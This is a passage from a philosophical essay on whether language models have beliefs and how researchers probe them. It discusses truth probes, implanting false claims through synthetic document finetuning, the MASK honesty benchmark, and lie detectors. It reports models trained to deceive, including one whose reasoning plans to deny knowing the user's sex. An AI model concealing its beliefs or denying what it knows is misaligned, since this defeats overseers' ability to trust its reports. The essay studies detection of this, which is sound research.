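Here p(x⁺) is the probability the probe gives the "Yes" version, and p(x⁻) is the probability it gives the "No" version. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if either probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5.

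If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The loss would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if the probe gave both answers 0.5, and 0 if it gave them 1 and 0.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also misled one model by first showing it questions with wrong answers. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so the model seemed to contain better information than it gave in its answers.

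The method relies on the norm that beliefs ought to be consistent, and assumes that we can therefore recognise a system's beliefs by their consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that far too many other things are equally consistent. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as having an even number of letters, a probe could give "Yes" 1 and "No" 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probe's loss would be 0 for every question, even if the property had nothing to do with truth.

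A probe that separates true answers from false ones may still give 0 to the true ones and 1 to the false ones, since swapping the two values also leaves the loss at 0. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so they still needed the right answers for this step, though they suggested a way to avoid this. A similar problem arose in the tea example, where reversing everything also left the evidence unchanged.

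The proof shows that irrelevant probes exist, but not that the method will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. In one, probes were supposed to detect whether a film review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" to half the examples and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many probes sorted the examples perfectly by the added word.

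In another experiment, each example included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. In a third, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes then had to classify texts Alice hadn't yet commented on. Almost half of those trained by contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answers about companies that Alice would have given, but did well on everything else.

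Farquhar and colleagues are cautious about claiming that these probes found Alice's beliefs. In the experiment with film reviews, a probe would have got the same results by detecting only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end.

### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test can identify a belief. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

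| Condition | What researchers check | Main source of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know. | The normative view |
| Coherence | The readings are consistent, and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence. | The normative view |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. | What researchers find useful |
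| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces its answer. | The state's causal role |

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter starts by assuming that a stranger knows whether it is raining, but not that she is right about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training texts, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds.

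Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, and nearly every settled truth is also something that most scientists accept and anyone can look up. So a probe that does well may be detecting whether a claim is widely accepted instead of whether it is true. The same doubt arises over whether a chatbot's state means "the bridge opened in 1871" or "texts say the bridge opened in 1871". Coherence doesn't remove the doubt, since widely accepted claims are mostly consistent with one another.

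Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern of activations separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. They allow that a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way and would then have beliefs in some sense, though researchers would have no systematic way to read them. A mind can surely have beliefs that are inconvenient to study, so uniformity is a better test of whether a probe is worth using than of whether a system has beliefs.

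To illustrate how researchers could test whether a model uses an internal state, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that the probe classifies "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was relying on the state they altered. Without such a test, they could not rule out that the probe was detecting information that is present in the network but doesn't affect what the network does.

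The use condition is functional only in Stich's sense, since it concerns a state's causes and effects and not its purpose. Millikan or Shea would also want to know whether training preserved the state *because* it tracked the truth, which none of the four conditions covers. Researchers with copies of a network from different stages of training could look for evidence of this, for example by checking whether the state began to affect the model's answers when training began to reward true ones.

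The omission matters for deciding what counts as an error. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had proposed that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. Herrmann and Levinstein think this adds nothing for belief, because a model that marks sentences as true or false could obviously mark one wrongly. But whether marking a popular falsehood as true is an error depends on what the state is for, as with the misprinted date of the bridge.

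### Cakes baked at 450 degrees

Another way to study a model's beliefs is to try to give it a new one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 24 false claims. Some were plausible pieces of recent news and others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A typical one was that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. In most of their experiments the researchers implanted one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta. They compared three methods:

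- In *prompting*, they wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the one that worked best.
- In *mechanistic editing*, they altered selected parts of the network directly.
- In *synthetic document finetuning*, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

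They then measured what they call *belief depth*. First they tested whether the model applied the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Then they challenged the model, for example by telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes to compare the claim with things the model already treated as true.

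Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Prompting did well on the first test, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Training on invented documents had the deepest effect. The trained models used the claim in unfamiliar tasks, defended it in debate and cited supporting details from the documents. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model designed to reason at length, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

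Claims that contradicted basic science were less secure. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether this model believed the law. Stich would ask why we want to know, as he did about little Alice and Einstein's equation. We can say the model believes the law if we want to predict its answers to physics problems, but not if we want it to check a textbook. Dennett could say that no single answer is right, just as no single wiring diagram is right for a partly melted amplifier.

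The probes disagreed with some of the other tests. The researchers trained a standard probe on true and false statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. It usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the model had been trained on documents or only prompted. But the prompted model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Perhaps the probe was detecting what was true in the situation the prompt described, not what the model would maintain outside it.

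Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test on a smaller model, into which they implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on these subjects and 20 others, each time leaving out one subject for testing. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Their successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of those words.

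Like Stich's method, this one compares states for similarity, but Slocum and colleagues compare the new state with the model's other knowledge rather than with their own mental states. This is an advantage with a system that may reason very differently from us, but it also limits the conclusion. If the cake claim behaves just like the model's knowledge that Paris is in France, then the model believes the cake claim if it believes that Paris is in France. Someone can therefore accept every result and still doubt that language models have any beliefs.

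### Telling a lie from a mistake

A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a bridge may be mistaken, or it may have the right date and be hiding it. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates these cases by questioning a model in two ways. Researchers first ask neutrally and, if the model answers consistently, take that answer as its belief. They then give the model a reason to answer differently. If it contradicts its earlier answer, they count this as a lie.

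If the chatbot says 1871 both when asked neutrally and under pressure, it is honest but wrong. If it says 1874 when asked neutrally but 1871 under pressure, it has lied. Ren and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more accurate but not more honest. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which a reply is a lie if someone has told the model to deceive and the model gets wrong a statement it otherwise gets right.

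Both rules assume that a model is sincere unless something gives it a reason not to be. This is a sensible normative assumption, and we make it about each other. But we can't justify it from the model's answers, because a model that lied even when asked neutrally, like the chatbot that always deceives, would appear to have false beliefs rather than to be lying.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute consider models trained to hide something. They define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is therefore lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the words as a conditioned reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave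 deceptively, and found little evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If a lie detector failed on these models, the reason may be that they were not lying.

Researchers trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One had a hidden belief that the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*, and its reasoning gave the user's sex as the explanation. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information, although its reasoning contained the answer and a plan to deny knowing it.

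The translation is better evidence of belief than the reasoning alone, because the supposed belief affected a task in which nobody had asked about it. But the case is awkward for anyone who thinks a state's content comes from the information it carries. If training made the model treat every user as a woman, its state never varied with the user's sex and so carried no information about it. A functional theorist would do better to follow Millikan and ask what the rest of the system uses the state for.

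The researchers then compared four lie detectors. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors used the models' activations or word probabilities. These three had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told a model to lie, but scored only 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained models. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82. But this comparison favoured it, because the researchers had deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

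Cooney and colleagues see a circularity in testing lie detectors. They need models that are certainly lying, but to show that a model is lying, they have to show what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. So they can test detectors only on lies that somebody can already detect another way. Dennett described a similar circle when he argued that psychologists can't first list a person's beliefs and then measure how rational she is.

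Despite this circularity, a detector that is right more often than chance could still help auditors decide which models to examine more closely. But Cooney and colleagues think current methods are far from supporting a claim such as "there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal".

### Whether the model or a character believes it

Some critics think language models have no beliefs for these tests to find. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but we still keep track of the truth about many things, because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Keeping track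 of the truth could likewise help a model predict what people will write.

A harder objection is that a language model plays characters. Predicting text from the internet requires predicting what a chemist, an astrologer or a political party's supporter would say next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect models to contain many states that represent other people's beliefs. Each character's beliefs would be roughly consistent, so we couldn't use coherence to identify which set is the model's own, and perhaps none of them is. The helpful assistant may be another character that developers have trained the model to play most of the time.

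The objection also applies to the study of lying. If researchers instruct a model to play someone who thinks Paris is in Spain, the model may not be lying when it says that Paris is in Spain. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their prompts may have led models to sincerely adopt a false belief, so they use those prompts mainly to compare detectors with one another.

A philosopher who follows Dennett can answer that we already know how to distinguish an actor's beliefs from her character's. An actor who cries that the castle is on fire doesn't run out of the theatre. We predict her behavior better if we suppose that she believes there is no fire and wants to give a good performance. Similarly, suppose a model playing someone who thinks that cakes bake at 450 °F still sets the oven to 350 °F when it controls a real kitchen. We would then predict its behavior best by supposing that it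 believes cakes bake at 350 °F and is playing a part.

The experiments by Slocum and colleagues give this answer some support. The model often dropped the claim that came from a prompt when challenged, which is more like playing a role. It usually kept the claim that came from thousands of documents, even when the researchers told it to say what it actually believed, which is more like having a belief. A critic could reply that this instruction only asks the model to play another character, one who speaks frankly. But if the model says and does the same things about cakes whichever character it plays, the critic needs to explain what more a belief would require.

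On the functional view, a model that gives the same answer in every role doesn't necessarily believe it, since all the people it imitates might agree. Whether it believes the answer also depends on what function training selected the underlying state to perform. A similarity theorist would give more weight to the differences between a model and an actor. An actor has a life outside the play in which she has to act on her own beliefs, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a language model.

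In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers go beyond detecting single beliefs and describe AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, including beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. Ideally, they would keep a running record of a system's relevant attitudes, a practice he calls *thought logging*.

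Such a record might show that a model believes that cakes bake at 350 °F and is pretending to be someone who disagrees. A truth probe can't show this, because it only classifies individual sentences as true or false. It doesn't distinguish between the model believing a sentence, supposing it for the sake of a story and attributing it to Alice. But to build the record, researchers would first have to decide which states count as beliefs, and that depends on which view of belief is right.
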